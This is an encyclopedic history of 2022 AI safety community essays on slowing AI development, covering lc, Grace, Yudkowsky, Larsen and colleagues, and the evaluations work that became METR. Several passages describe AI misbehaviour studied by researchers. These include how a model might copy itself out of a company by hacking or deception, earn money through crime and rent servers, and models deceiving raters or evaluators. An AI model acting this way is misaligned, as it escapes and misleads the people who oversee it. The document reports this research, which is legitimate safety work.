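# Proposals within the AI safety community in 2022 to slow AI development

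## The AI safety community in 2022 and the texts that proposed slowing down

In 2022 several writers in the AI safety community proposed slowing AI, which meant taking deliberate steps to make dangerous AI arrive later. These steps ranged from declining a job to passing a legal ban. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers and funders who work on catastrophic risk from AI. Many of its members feared that a system more capable than people would escape human control and kill everyone, and they had mostly responded by looking for ways to make such a system safe. Most of them had thought that delaying it was hopeless or likely to do harm. The writers who proposed slowing down thought the community had dismissed the idea too quickly.

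The debate took place mainly on two websites. LessWrong is the forum of the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason better about difficult questions and took up AI risk early. The Effective Altruism Forum is for people who use evidence and argument to decide how their money and careers can do the most good. The two movements overlap heavily, and authors often posted the same essay on both sites.

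### Capabilities, alignment and timelines

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, while alignment research works on the technical problem of making them pursue what their makers intend. In 2022 the people doing the two kinds of research were often colleagues. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the situation to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil company employees and environmental activists went to the same parties and thought of each other as fellow professionals. He noted that two of the largest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two largest capabilities companies, and that people worried about safety had helped to found both.

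A single piece of work can also both improve safety and speed up AI development. In *AI acceleration from a safety perspective*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tilman Räuker gave the example of a safety researcher who works with the newest language models and, in doing so, learns to set up clusters of processors more efficiently. That knowledge would help any company that obtained it. For this reason, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, had stopped publishing its research by default.

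Alignment was a much smaller field than capabilities research. Hobbhahn and Räuker searched a large preprint archive for work from 2021 and found 533 papers matching AI safety keywords and at least 35,000 matching general AI terms. They estimated that about one paper in a hundred was on safety, though they admitted that the method was crude. Linch, a forum user who commented on Akash Wasil's *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), guessed that there were 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people working on capabilities, which gives the same ratio.

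Both groups focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Community members call estimates of when AGI will arrive "timelines". In July 2022 the pseudonymous Norman Borlaug, in *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, cited a forecast of 13 years, or about 2035, from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, in the essay that Linch was answering, assumed 5 to 15 years. Many in the community believed that nobody yet knew how to align an AGI, so these estimates also served as deadlines for alignment research.

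### The position the community had settled into

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, drew on years of conversation within the community in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She wrote that people around her widely accepted that one should not actively speed AI up, but dismissed or ignored proposals to slow it down. Some worked seriously on related ideas, such as moving effort from riskier to safer research, or having AI companies coordinate later, for instance when one of them was about to release a dangerous system. She found hardly anyone explicitly considering measures to slow AI now.

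Larsen and his co-authors recalled that until a few months before their November essay, their career advice to technically minded newcomers had nearly always been to work on the core problems of alignment. Members of the community also commonly took jobs on safety teams at AI companies. Borlaug complained that the community was betting everything on a handful of alignment researchers inside the top laboratories, and claimed to know nobody who was working to slow capabilities research.

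This seems to conflict with an estimate by Larsen and colleagues that about 20% of alignment researchers were already "buying time", their name for work whose main benefit is that AGI arrives later or that companies take more care before building it. But they defined the category very broadly, including experimental papers that make the dangers of misaligned AI more concrete and conferences that bring safety researchers together with company staff. Many of the people they counted would probably not have described themselves as slowing AI development.

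Hobbhahn and Räuker show most clearly where the limits of the debate lay, because they mapped the range of opinion on "acceleration", meaning anything that shortens timelines. They found four views. The most cautious is that anything that brings AGI closer is bad. Others accept some acceleration as a side effect of alignment work, since the public will only adopt safe models that also perform well. A third group wants safety-minded organisations to lead the field so that they can decide who gets access to the best models and computing power. Finally, anyone confident that alignment research will succeed in time can welcome acceleration outright, although Hobbhahn and Räuker thought that the vast majority of effective altruists did not. They did not choose among the first three views. Even the most cautious view is only about community members holding back themselves, and none of the four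 includes making other people go slower.

The reaction on LessWrong was similar. When the pair reposted their essay there as *How harmful are improvements in AI?*, a member of EleutherAI, a collective that releases language models for anyone to use, defended the group's conduct. The member argued that EleutherAI's models were far behind the best ones and so added little to progress towards AGI, and that alignment researchers needed access to large models for their findings to apply to more advanced systems.

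AI policy was also a small profession, and its best-known institution was the Oxford-based Centre for the Governance of AI. Alexander thought highly of many people in the profession, but when he asked them what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret.

Accounts differ on how little the community discussed slowing down. The LessWrong user lc called the subject a "quasi-taboo", and Grace agreed. Some of lc's readers did not. One had discussed the idea with various people, off and on, for five years, and lc conceded that "taboo" was too strong a word. Alexander wrote that the movement often asked itself whether to slow AI down, but the two examples he linked both dated from that same spring and summer. Grace warned that she had only one person's view of a large community. Private conversations clearly took place, but little seems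 to have been written down.

 

Little had been written about slowing AI. In the summer of 2022, someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what the community thought of the idea, in a post titled *Slowing down AI progress?* They had found only one recent blog post about it. As late as April 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled the reading list *Slowing AI*, could find little research on whether or how to slow AI, and wrote that the subject had no experts.

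### Two older ideas

The community's attitude drew on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to bring AI risk to a wider public. The first, the technological completion conjecture, holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture sets no date, so someone can accept it and still think that AGI might come in 2035 or in 2085 depending on what people do. But readers could easily take it to mean that resisting a particular technology is pointless. Grace often met this attitude in people who spoke of technology as a fixed path, and of any attempt to slow part of it as both futile and extreme.

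Bostrom's second idea, differential technological development, was to hold back dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speed up the ones that protect against such threats. Applied to AI, this means finishing alignment research before AGI arrives. Bostrom's wording covers both ways of doing this, speeding up alignment research and delaying capabilities. The community put most of its effort into speeding up alignment research.

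### The texts of 2022

Five essays, one of them with a sequel, make up the core of the debate.

- 5 April: lc posted *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* on LessWrong. People who expect alignment to fail, lc argued, should try to persuade the researchers building AGI to stop, through outreach and nonviolent pressure. The post has the highest score of any under LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* tag, with 687 points.
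- July: Borlaug, also on LessWrong, called for slowing AI through burdensome regulation, on the grounds that modern governments are very good at producing it.
- 8 August: Alexander explained on his blog why most of the community was not campaigning against AI companies. He took the case for doing so seriously but found more to say for keeping on good terms with the companies. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried the essay a day later.
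- 5 November: Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez published their essay on buying time, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They wanted 40 to 60% of alignment researchers to work on it. *Ways to buy time*, with more concrete suggestions, followed on 12 November.
- 22 December: Grace published her essay on the AI Impacts website and on LessWrong. She held no firm view that anyone should slow AI research, but thought that the first guess should be "probably" and that the community owed the question much more thought. On Twitter, as peterhartree's *Katja Grace: Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) records, she put the number of reasons people had for dismissing the idea at "like eighteen", and disputed them.

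All of these texts except Grace's came out before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced language models to a mass public. Grace's essay appeared three weeks after the release and three months before the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But she had been arguing about the subject in person for what she called "the past many months", and much of her essay replies to objections that Alexander had listed in August.

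Alexander linked to lc and Borlaug, and Grace cited both Alexander and lc. Opinion shifted gradually. About a year after posting the July essay, Borlaug described it as emotional and not very careful, but maintained that many of the reasons people had then given against slowing AI looked "pretty dumb" in hindsight. In July 2025, the forum user GideonF wrote in *The AGI awakeness valley of doom and three pathways to slowing* that slowing AI had become a far more popular position in the community since Grace's essay.

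### Whether lc was the first

In April, lc expressed surprise at being, as far as lc knew, the first person to write a LessWrong post on the subject. The tag page partly supports this. The only earlier post listed there, published by Hobbhahn and Räuker on 15 February 2022, discussed whether safety researchers should speed AI up and received 15 points and four comments. But the page doesn't reliably show who wrote first, since it omits even Borlaug's essay.

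The idea that delay would help is much older. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, asked whether slower world economic growth might improve the chances of developing "Friendly AI" (FAI), his term for what people now call aligned AI. He expected work on FAI to depend on a long series of insights, each building on the last, so adding researchers would not speed it up much. He thought builders of unfriendly AI could divide their work among many people and make better use of raw computing power, so slower growth would hold them back more. However, he did not propose slowing the world economy. He added a note that trying to do so would be a poor use of the movement's resources and that many ways of attempting it were risky.

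LessWrong users had come closer to a proposal the year before, when they debated at length whether governments could delay brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) by regulating the few expensive factories that make advanced chips. Some readers mistook the discussion for an endorsement of terrorism, which may help explain why few people returned to the topic.

So lc's claim holds only in a narrow form. Others had already written on LessWrong about the benefits of delay and about one way states could bring it about, but asking the community itself to go to AGI developers and persuade them to stop seems to have been new there. Within days, *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, which was on the site by 9 April, asked the related question of how likely failure would have to be before alignment researchers should tell everyone else to work on something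 different.

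## The argument from pessimism about alignment

The most direct case for slowing AI in 2022 started from despair about alignment. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI built soon would probably be catastrophic.
2. Researchers will probably not solve alignment in time.
3. Delay is good in itself, because people get to live longer, or it gives alignment research a chance to succeed.
4. Legal and non-violent ways to cause delay exist.
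5. So people who expect both the catastrophe and the failure of alignment research should put effort into delay.

lc came closest to making the whole argument. Kerry Vaughan, who argued on Twitter that summer, expected researchers to solve alignment if they had long enough, and Grace reached a similar conclusion from a fairly low estimate of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky was gloomier than any of them, yet he thought that delay would achieve very little.

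### lc's comparison with Iran

lc began with Israel, which fears that Iran would use a nuclear weapon against it. Israel has missile defences, but it is a small country and cannot count on them to stop a nuclear attack. So it also tries to make the bomb arrive later. It gets its allies to impose sanctions, sabotages Iranian facilities and tries to persuade nuclear researchers to defect. In the analogy, missile defence corresponds to alignment, and these other measures correspond to slowing AI.

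lc thought that an Israeli strategist would not be impressed by the objection that Iran will get the bomb eventually anyway. Iran might never succeed, or might succeed only after everyone now living in Israel had died, and even a short delay would give every Israeli more time to live. lc took more seriously the objection that pressure would harden Iran's resolve, but pointed out that Iran was already working on a weapon and that obstructing people's work usually slows it down.

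Many LessWrong readers believed that AGI would be far worse than an Iranian bomb, and some had almost no hope for alignment research. lc could not understand why these readers spent so little time trying to get AGI researchers to stop. lc saw preventing or delaying a catastrophe as the community's real goal, and a mathematical theory of alignment as only one means to it. On this view, the more pessimistic people were about alignment, the more time they should spend on slowing AI.

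An earlier LessWrong post, *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, had also drawn on nuclear policy. Its author noted that governments can act against proliferation with measures ranging from sanctions to war, and wanted to explain the danger of AGI to foreign policy experts so they might consider similar measures. But the author warned that most of these measures were costly or destructive, and that a false alarm would do a lot of harm if alignment research was likely to work. Talking to researchers, as lc proposed, would do much less harm if the pessimists turned out to be wrong.

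Several readers doubted that Israel's policy was a good model. One cited game-theoretic models by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, which predicted that sanctions would destroy Iran's internal opposition to nuclear weapons. Another thought Israel should try to resolve the conflict instead of buying time. An Israeli reader replied that Israel could keep bombing nuclear facilities forever, as it had done successfully since the 1980s.

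That confidence now looks less justified. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign policy institute, published an analysis in June of that year, while Israel was openly attacking Iran. It doubted that Israel could keep setting the programme back with periodic strikes, and concluded that Iran would probably get a nuclear weapon eventually. It also noted that international inspectors can weigh Iran's enriched uranium, which spies cannot do. This does not refute lc's argument that delay is worth having even if it ends. But the case suggests that forcible delay can become harder to repeat, and can leave the side imposing it knowing less about what its opponent is doing.

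The analogy was awkward for someone who proposed only nonviolent measures, because people have accused Israel of killing Iranian scientists. One reader asked others not to harm AI researchers.

### The conversation with EleutherAI

lc had already tried outreach on a small scale, with members of EleutherAI. lc thought that its conduct before 2022 had probably been worse for safety than OpenAI's, because it gave away the kind of model that OpenAI kept to itself and sometimes published capabilities research. lc was surprised to find that most of the people involved already agreed that AGI was dangerous.

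lc raised the matter in the alignment channel of EleutherAI's chat server. Members answered with a standard post defending their policy, which lc had already read and thought made no sense. lc then argued politely for about an hour with Leo Gao and a couple of others. By the end, some of them admitted that a blog post the group had published on rotary embeddings, a technique for representing word order in language models, had been bad. Some also admitted to a possibly unhealthy interest in publishing impressive work, however dangerous it was.

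lc had "no idea" whether the conversation had helped in the long term, but felt that it had. Soon afterwards EleutherAI began trying to use its models for alignment research. However, the group had already alluded to such plans in writing, so it might have done this anyway. Nor was lc sure that EleutherAI's work had ever brought AGI closer, and if it had not, there was little to gain from stopping it. lc suggested that a proper organisation could assess such questions. It could also compare different approaches, talk to people more than once and help them find other careers. lc did not feel able to found one and begged readers to do so.

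EleutherAI was also an easy audience, because its members already accepted the danger. One commenter warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share those beliefs and would react badly to a stranger who told them they were speeding up everyone's death. lc agreed that outreach to those companies would need a different approach. The episode is some evidence that researchers who accept the danger will listen to criticism, but it does not show how sceptics would respond.

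lc saw a further advantage in approaching people who were already building AGI. Warnings to the wider field might attract newcomers excited by AGI's power, whereas these people were already doing the most harmful work they could. Another commenter disputed that there was no downside. Many people who say they work on AGI are only adjusting algorithms to score better on benchmarks, and the commenter thought that the ideas guiding their research mattered more than the label. By that reasoning, a conversation that got them thinking harder about AGI could make their work more dangerous.

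### Vaughan's attack on the companies

In July, Borlaug reproduced a Twitter thread in which Vaughan called AGI companies the cause of the problem the AI safety community was working on. Vaughan thought this was obvious, and had recently learned that members of the community considered it provocative. The thread described AI safety as a race between people trying to build AGI and people trying to align it, which alignment researchers would eventually win if they had enough time. Vaughan argued that OpenAI and DeepMind existed to build AGI, so each day their engineers worked left slightly less time for alignment.

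Vaughan anticipated the reply that Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who ran the two companies, could decline to release a system they had not aligned. Vaughan argued that this would not undo the harm, because the companies also made it easier for everyone else to build AGI by publishing studies, training researchers and selling products. Some members of the community, according to Vaughan, agreed with all of this but thought that nobody should say it, or at least that prominent effective altruists should not.

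The thread depends much less on pessimism than lc's post does. Vaughan thought that alignment was unlikely to be impossible, and wanted delay to give researchers time to finish. His accusation that the companies knew what they were doing was weaker. When Spencer Greenberg asked other Twitter users what they thought of Vaughan's criticism, Michael Page replied that people building AGI were not aware of the risks. He thought that nobody had set out the case very clearly, and that anyone who claimed a technology would kill everybody rightly had a lot to prove. If he was right, the community needed to explain the danger better before it could expect anyone to stop.

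### Grace's complaint about double standards

Grace opened her essay with an imaginary conversation about the community's history. One group announces that it will design a perfectly good, godlike AI. A second group says this sounds ambitious, and the first answers that its members are very clever and it might work. After fifteen years the first group gives up. The second asks whether it is now time to try to stop people from building dangerous AI. The first replies that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that its members are not delusional.

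She complained that the community judged alignment research and slowing AI by different standards. People responded to a huge obstacle in alignment research with a huge effort, but took an obstacle to slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject. She compared them to a friend who does not really want to go to the beach and thinks of a new problem each time someone solves one. If Yudkowsky had treated alignment this way in 2005, she wrote, he would have noticed the difficulties and gone home, and there would be no AI safety community.

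Pessimism about alignment is a good reason to examine proposals to slow AI development before dismissing them. It does not show that coordination is easier than alignment, and Grace claimed only that it was far from obvious which was harder. Coordination also calls for more care, because a failed public campaign can make later ones harder, while a failed alignment idea usually just wastes some of its author's time.

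### Why Yudkowsky expected little from delay

By lc's reasoning, Yudkowsky should have been the strongest supporter of delay. He explained his view of the situation in two essays in 2022, while working at MIRI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on April Fools' Day. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should try to help it die with slightly more dignity. Readers argued about whether he meant it. According to a comment that he and his colleague Nate Soares endorsed, the only jokes were the title and an answer near the end about whether the post was a joke.

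Yudkowsky defined "dignity" as humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and doubling the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the probability from 33% to 50% adds one bit, and so does raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%. He thought the real probability was so low that it would still round to 0% after doubling. This measure gave people a reason to keep working even when they did not expect to survive.

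On this measure, restraint by AI companies counts as progress. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would die with more dignity if DeepMind and Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI employees) understood the danger and backed off. He expected humanity to die anyway, because Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. So he and lc agreed that restraint would help, but disagreed about how much.

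The fuller argument is in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which he published in June with 43 numbered points:

- The chips that developers need are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Over time, groups with less and less computing power become able to build AGI.
- Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to.
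- If all the powerful developers hold back, they only postpone the deadline. To remove it, the whole world would have to stop progress in both hardware and software completely.
- Somebody therefore has to use an aligned AGI to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky called this a "pivotal act". His example was burning all the world's graphics processors, which he offered as a rough guide to the power required and did not recommend.
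- Any system that can do this can also kill everyone, so its developers must align it correctly on their first attempt.

He would have accepted an AGI that performed such a task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought that researchers could solve alignment if they had a century and could retry after every failure. But he expected a delay to be short and the existing field to waste much of it. Most of its members, he wrote, chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and the field had no way to recognise real progress.

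"Death With Dignity" also gives two warnings relevant to lc's proposal, though Yudkowsky did not aim them at lc. He thought that a plan which seems to have a 40% chance of working in a complicated and untested field has no chance in practice. He also thought that desperate people tend to invent harmful plans and then dismiss objections on the grounds that everyone is doomed anyway. lc had defended outreach similarly, at least in the Iranian case, by suggesting that almost any intervention would probably improve matters.

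Grace quoted both of Yudkowsky's essays and replied that a delay of even a couple of years could be well worth having. She also doubted that delays would be so short, since regulation and public distaste have often held technologies back for much longer. She added that his story presumes a world full of groups that either want to destroy it or badly misunderstand the danger. She suspected that people worried about AI tended to treat every force as either zero or unlimited, and so saw a temporary delay as no delay at all. Much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on his one- and two-year figures, and he gave no calculation for either.

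Other alignment researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky about how AGI would arrive. One commenter on "AGI Ruin" pointed to Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, who expected more gradual development, with early signs of misalignment and perhaps smaller disasters along the way. In that case, no single project would need to perform a pivotal act. Developers with safer systems would need to stay ahead of the others and catch failures early, and slowing the less careful developers would help with both.

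Yudkowsky's pessimism about governments was largely separate from his pessimism about alignment, and he explained his view of governments in much less detail. A reply to *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* suggested that MIRI had considered coordinating a ban or slowdown and found it as hopeless as the alternatives. Another reader asked MIRI to publish its reasons, because Yudkowsky tended to give them in single sentences.

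Yudkowsky had allowed in "AGI Ruin" that a complete worldwide halt would work, and in 2023 he called for a shutdown. MIRI later moved in the same direction. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that the organisation's top priority was now public communication and policy change, and that it had grown more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time. lc had given the same pessimism as the reason for working on delay.

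### Whether others would take the researchers' place

A reader of lc's post objected that Iran has a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, while AI development is diffuse and does not depend on any one group. If DeepMind and OpenAI closed, other laboratories would hire their staff, people in related fields could retrain, and all of them would have plenty of processors.

lc replied that very few organisations were actually bringing AGI closer. Many companies used machine learning, but only teams like DeepMind's were consistently getting past the main intellectual obstacles. AGI would probably come from a combination of greater computing power, which nobody in the community could control, and insights that the top laboratories discovered and published. Campaigners might be able to influence those insights by talking to the researchers, who in lc's opinion often published for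 status and intellectual excitement and not for money.

lc accepted that this would not always be true. Delaying tactics would probably fail once few secrets remained, or once everyone knew that one to ten billion dollars would be enough to build AGI, because the leading laboratories would then have nothing left to publish that could speed things up. lc wanted to keep the world out of that situation for as long as possible, and thought that alignment researchers should carry on with their work while other people tried to cause delay.

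How long restraint would last depends largely on how much the followers learn from the leaders. Yudkowsky listed published algorithms as one reason others would catch up. If those algorithms come mainly from the leading companies, then a leader that stops publishing also slows everyone behind it, as Vaughan's thread implies, and catching up could take longer than a year or two. If progress comes mainly from spending more on computers, any rich company can continue alone. lc thought that insights mattered more, but also credited recent progress to large companies' willingness to spend, which competitors can easily copy.

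Another critic thought the comparison with Israel overstated the community's power. Israel is a state and can ignore other countries' laws, whereas lc was proposing an amateur campaign against research that the United States would treat as a national interest. lc saw little sign in 2022 that Congress or the State Department was committed to AGI. Private companies did most of the work and employed the sort of people who tended to worry about human extinction.

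### How much pessimism the argument needs

lc described it as the consensus among alignment researchers that AGI would almost certainly turn out badly if someone built it immediately. Another commenter flatly denied this. A colleague of Yudkowsky's wrote that most people working full-time on alignment put the risk far lower than he did. Some readers did not accept that AGI would be either wonderful or disastrous. One expected a range of outcomes with most of the probability in the middle, and considered this a legitimate reason to reject lc's strategy.

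The claim that delay is good in itself is much weaker for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% than for lc's intended reader, who might put it at 90%. At 90%, a year's delay will probably give people another year of life, but at 10% it will probably just postpone whatever benefits AGI brings, which might include cures for diseases that kill people in the meantime.

Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity can still hope that delay will help alignment research. The value of a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk. A year that cut the risk from 10% to 8% would do more for humanity's chance of survival than a year that left a 90% risk unchanged. Grace, for example, wanted to consider delay without being very pessimistic. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of destroying humanity, and she noted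 that about half of the respondents were more pessimistic than she was.

If alignment is impossible, delaying AI cannot help alignment research succeed. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter on Borlaug's essay concluded that slowing AI would then be irrelevant, since the catastrophe would come anyway. Another replied that everyone in AI safety should in that case switch to slowing or stopping AI. The disagreement depends on whether people can refrain from building AGI indefinitely. If they can, a permanent ban is the obvious goal. Even if they cannot, a delay still gives everyone alive some extra time, which was lc's original point about Israel.

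## What the authors meant by slowing AI, and the measures they proposed

Grace counted three things as "slowing down dangerous AI". The broadest is slower AI progress in general, which would follow if funding for the whole field fell. The second is a shift of effort from riskier work to safer work. If very large models worried enough people, for example, researchers and money might go to other kinds of AI. The third is a halt to a whole category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. Grace's example was an agreement among AI researchers that certain systems posed a catastrophic risk and that nobody should develop them until that risk was gone. She accepted that this might rule out some systems permanently.

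Grace's definition includes people who don't want slowness as such and only want proof of safety before a particular step, since waiting for the proof takes time. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the definition was too broad. Commenting on peterhartree's forum post about the essay, he listed some of the measures Grace had grouped together, including cutting investment in computing power, moving people from capabilities to safety work, agreeing on best practices and raising the alarm. He wrote that many of these were already happening and that only some were about speed. He would have limited the definition to reducing the rate at which the world's best or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. He agreed that few people were working on that.

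Another reader, Seo Sanghyeon, suggested that restraint in deployment would also slow progress, by reducing funding. Brundage thought the link was weak. He said computing had become cheaper mostly because of general progress in semiconductors and demand from uses such as video games, and DeepMind had been useful to Google through products like speech synthesis, which did not depend on its most powerful systems. He allowed that this might be changing, as data centres accounted for more of the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia and more companies deployed large language models. Several of the measures proposed in 2022 apply to the release of AI systems, so by Brundage's definition they slow AI only if fewer releases lead to less research.

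### Refusing and persuading

The first possible action on Grace's list, which the community already accepted, was not to devote a career or millions of dollars to AI progress. The next was to persuade researchers, funders and hardware manufacturers to stop advancing AI too. If they disagreed, campaigners could still negotiate with them, pay them or criticise them in public. Grace also suggested organising the researchers who already thought their work might kill everyone, so that they could refuse to do it together. A company can replace one researcher who quits much more easily than twenty.

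In *Ways to buy time*, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez concentrated on persuasion. They assumed that timelines depend largely on the culture of the leading AI companies: how worried leaders and researchers are, whether they know of anything concrete to do, and what they would have to give up to do it. They matched their proposals to the reasons researchers had for not worrying. They wanted alignment researchers to talk one to one with those who had never heard the main arguments for AI risk, and proposed demonstrations of models deceiving people or seeking power for those who had heard the arguments but wanted evidence from real systems.

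Others thought an existing technique would solve the problem. For this group, the proposal was that alignment researchers look for flaws in the techniques companies were counting on, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Critics argued that RLHF also rewards a model for deceiving its raters.

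The essay warned that clumsy outreach might cost the community the respect of AGI researchers, and that events bringing the two groups together might produce ideas that sped up AGI. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was much more pessimistic. He thought that about half of the proposals would do net harm if people carried them out badly, and that people probably would at present.

Shah had asked at least 19 people to make the case to him for working on alignment, and only two did so without what he considered a clear flaw. Many had no good answer to the simple objection that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, basically did what its users wanted when it was able to, so a larger version should do the same. Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could make the case to his satisfaction, or 20 if they had to write their argument down beforehand and defend it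 unchanged. The earlier essay on buying time had asked for 40 to 60% of alignment researchers, which would be 120 to 180 people if there were 300.

Shah disliked the possibility that bad arguments might still frighten people into slowing down, because people with false beliefs about the danger would choose useless precautions. They might agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, for instance, and then ignore warnings about general-purpose models because nobody was using those for anything so dangerous. One reader replied that making a good case was a skill that someone could perhaps learn in one to three months. Shah agreed that people could learn it but did not expect most of them to try.

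His figures come from a single examiner who also did the marking, so they partly reflect how demanding he was. But a sceptical capabilities researcher could easily raise the same objection about InstructGPT. Shah liked the other half of the proposals, such as safety standards and support for company safety teams. He thought people should carry them out by joining those teams, which were already doing this work and knew what their companies could accept.

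### Company leaders or ordinary staff

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised a different complaint with Larsen in a discussion that Wasil moderated and wrote up. The call to buy time had made him picture people spreading the news of AI risk at random. He thought they should first work out which decisions they wanted from which people. A firm that sells software to hospitals, he said, should find out who chooses the software at each hospital and approach that person instead of advertising in medical magazines. Someone who wanted regulation should likewise look for the staff who would draft a law, the swing votes needed to pass it and the officials who would enforce it. Wentworth attributed 80% of the value to identifying and contacting such people.

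Larsen agreed that this was more efficient but thought talking to ordinary employees was still worthwhile. He believed OpenAI had only about a hundred of them, so an engineer's ideas could easily reach the leadership. Wentworth conceded that with so few people, one could simply talk to them all.

To show how an ordinary employee might matter, Larsen imagined one at OpenAI who tests a system during training and notices that it is rapidly becoming far more intelligent than people. The employee stops the run and takes a graph of the trend to the company's leaders. OpenAI warns DeepMind, both companies stop building larger systems, and they use the roughly human-level AI they already have to solve alignment. Larsen guessed that they would have about six months before anyone else caught up. The outcome depends on the employee, but also on leaders at two companies quickly making the right decision,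 so the example does little to show that campaigners should start with the staff.

Wentworth also doubted that educating employees would make a large organisation sensible. Once a company has more than about ten people, they cannot all follow each other's work, and as it grows it starts to promote people whose achievements are easy to see. He gave the example of Google engineers, who build new features because these count towards promotion and leave serious but hard-to-measure bugs unfixed. Convincing someone powerful that AI was dangerous was not always safe either. Elon Musk accepted this early on, but decided that the problem was too little access to AGI and helped to fund OpenAI.

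An alignment researcher commenting on *Ways to buy time* thought the community overrated the companies' control over what happened to their inventions. When one laboratory withheld its latest model, another soon released an equally good one for anyone to use. The commenter wanted more outreach to the people who use AI and those who might regulate them, and advised anyone worried about a particular company to talk to its management, because its researchers did not have the power to decide.

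Larsen said he wanted OpenAI to stop publishing capabilities research immediately. Wentworth thought this was a more promising goal than general good sense, because outsiders can easily see when a company breaks a commitment not to publish.

### Publishing less and agreeing when to stop

Some companies had already made promises of this kind. Larsen and his co-authors noted that Anthropic had committed not to publish capabilities beyond the state of the art, and that Conjecture, an alignment company, had an internal policy on hazardous information that it hoped others would copy. OpenAI had pledged in its charter to stop competing with another project that was close to building AGI and help it instead. All of these promises were voluntary, and the three writers hoped they would spread by example.

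Grace suggested changing scientific publishing. A journal could check a result and announce that it existed without giving the details, record who was first, and pay scientists who took part. Researchers would still get credit, which lc had named as one motive for publishing dangerous work. Grace took the idea from the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues, who arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

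She also proposed that companies agree in advance on what they would do in well-defined future situations. They might call in outside experts, change an experiment or pause a whole line of research. But such an agreement only works if the companies can recognize those situations when they arise.

### The evaluations project and METR

Beth Barnes ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) under Paul Christiano, and in September 2022 she advertised for staff. She wanted to develop measurements on which companies could base commitments. Under such a commitment, once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would not train a larger one until it had reached a certain level of alignment.

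Barnes's team began with dangerous capabilities and worked out what a model would need to do to gain power. It might copy itself out of the company by hacking or tricking people, earn money through crime or ordinary work, and then rent servers to run more copies. The team broke such plans into smaller tasks and had existing models attempt them, using software that let a language model run commands and hand parts of a job to other copies of itself. She expected either to find clear obstacles that kept current models from succeeding or to produce alarming demonstrations that might persuade people who underestimated the danger.

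Larsen and his co-authors gave an example of how this could delay deployment. An imaginary company called Magma is about to release a model and asks ARC to test it. ARC finds that the model deceives people in certain situations, so Magma postpones the release and works with ARC to improve the model. Barnes's own proposal would also delay the training of the next model, which would count as slowing AI even by Brundage's narrow definition.

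Wentworth expected companies to game the tests. If employees earn praise and promotion for products that pass, they will build products to pass, even if they are vaguely aware that AI could be catastrophic. He thought keeping the tests secret and rewarding people who find new failures would help, but that no such remedy would fully prevent gaming. Larsen added that the problem would be worse if several companies relied on the same tests.

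By March 2023 the team had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities. That September it published an outline of "responsible scaling policies", in which a company states in advance which capabilities it can handle safely and when it would have to stop. In December it left ARC and became an independent nonprofit called METR. Looking back, METR took credit for the general acceptance that developers should test whether a model can copy itself to other servers, which companies had by then promised the White House they would do.

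METR now has much more access to AI companies than Barnes's team had in 2022. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and named METR as an example. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that this work had begun and proposed requiring it by law.

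METR staff had already spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment.

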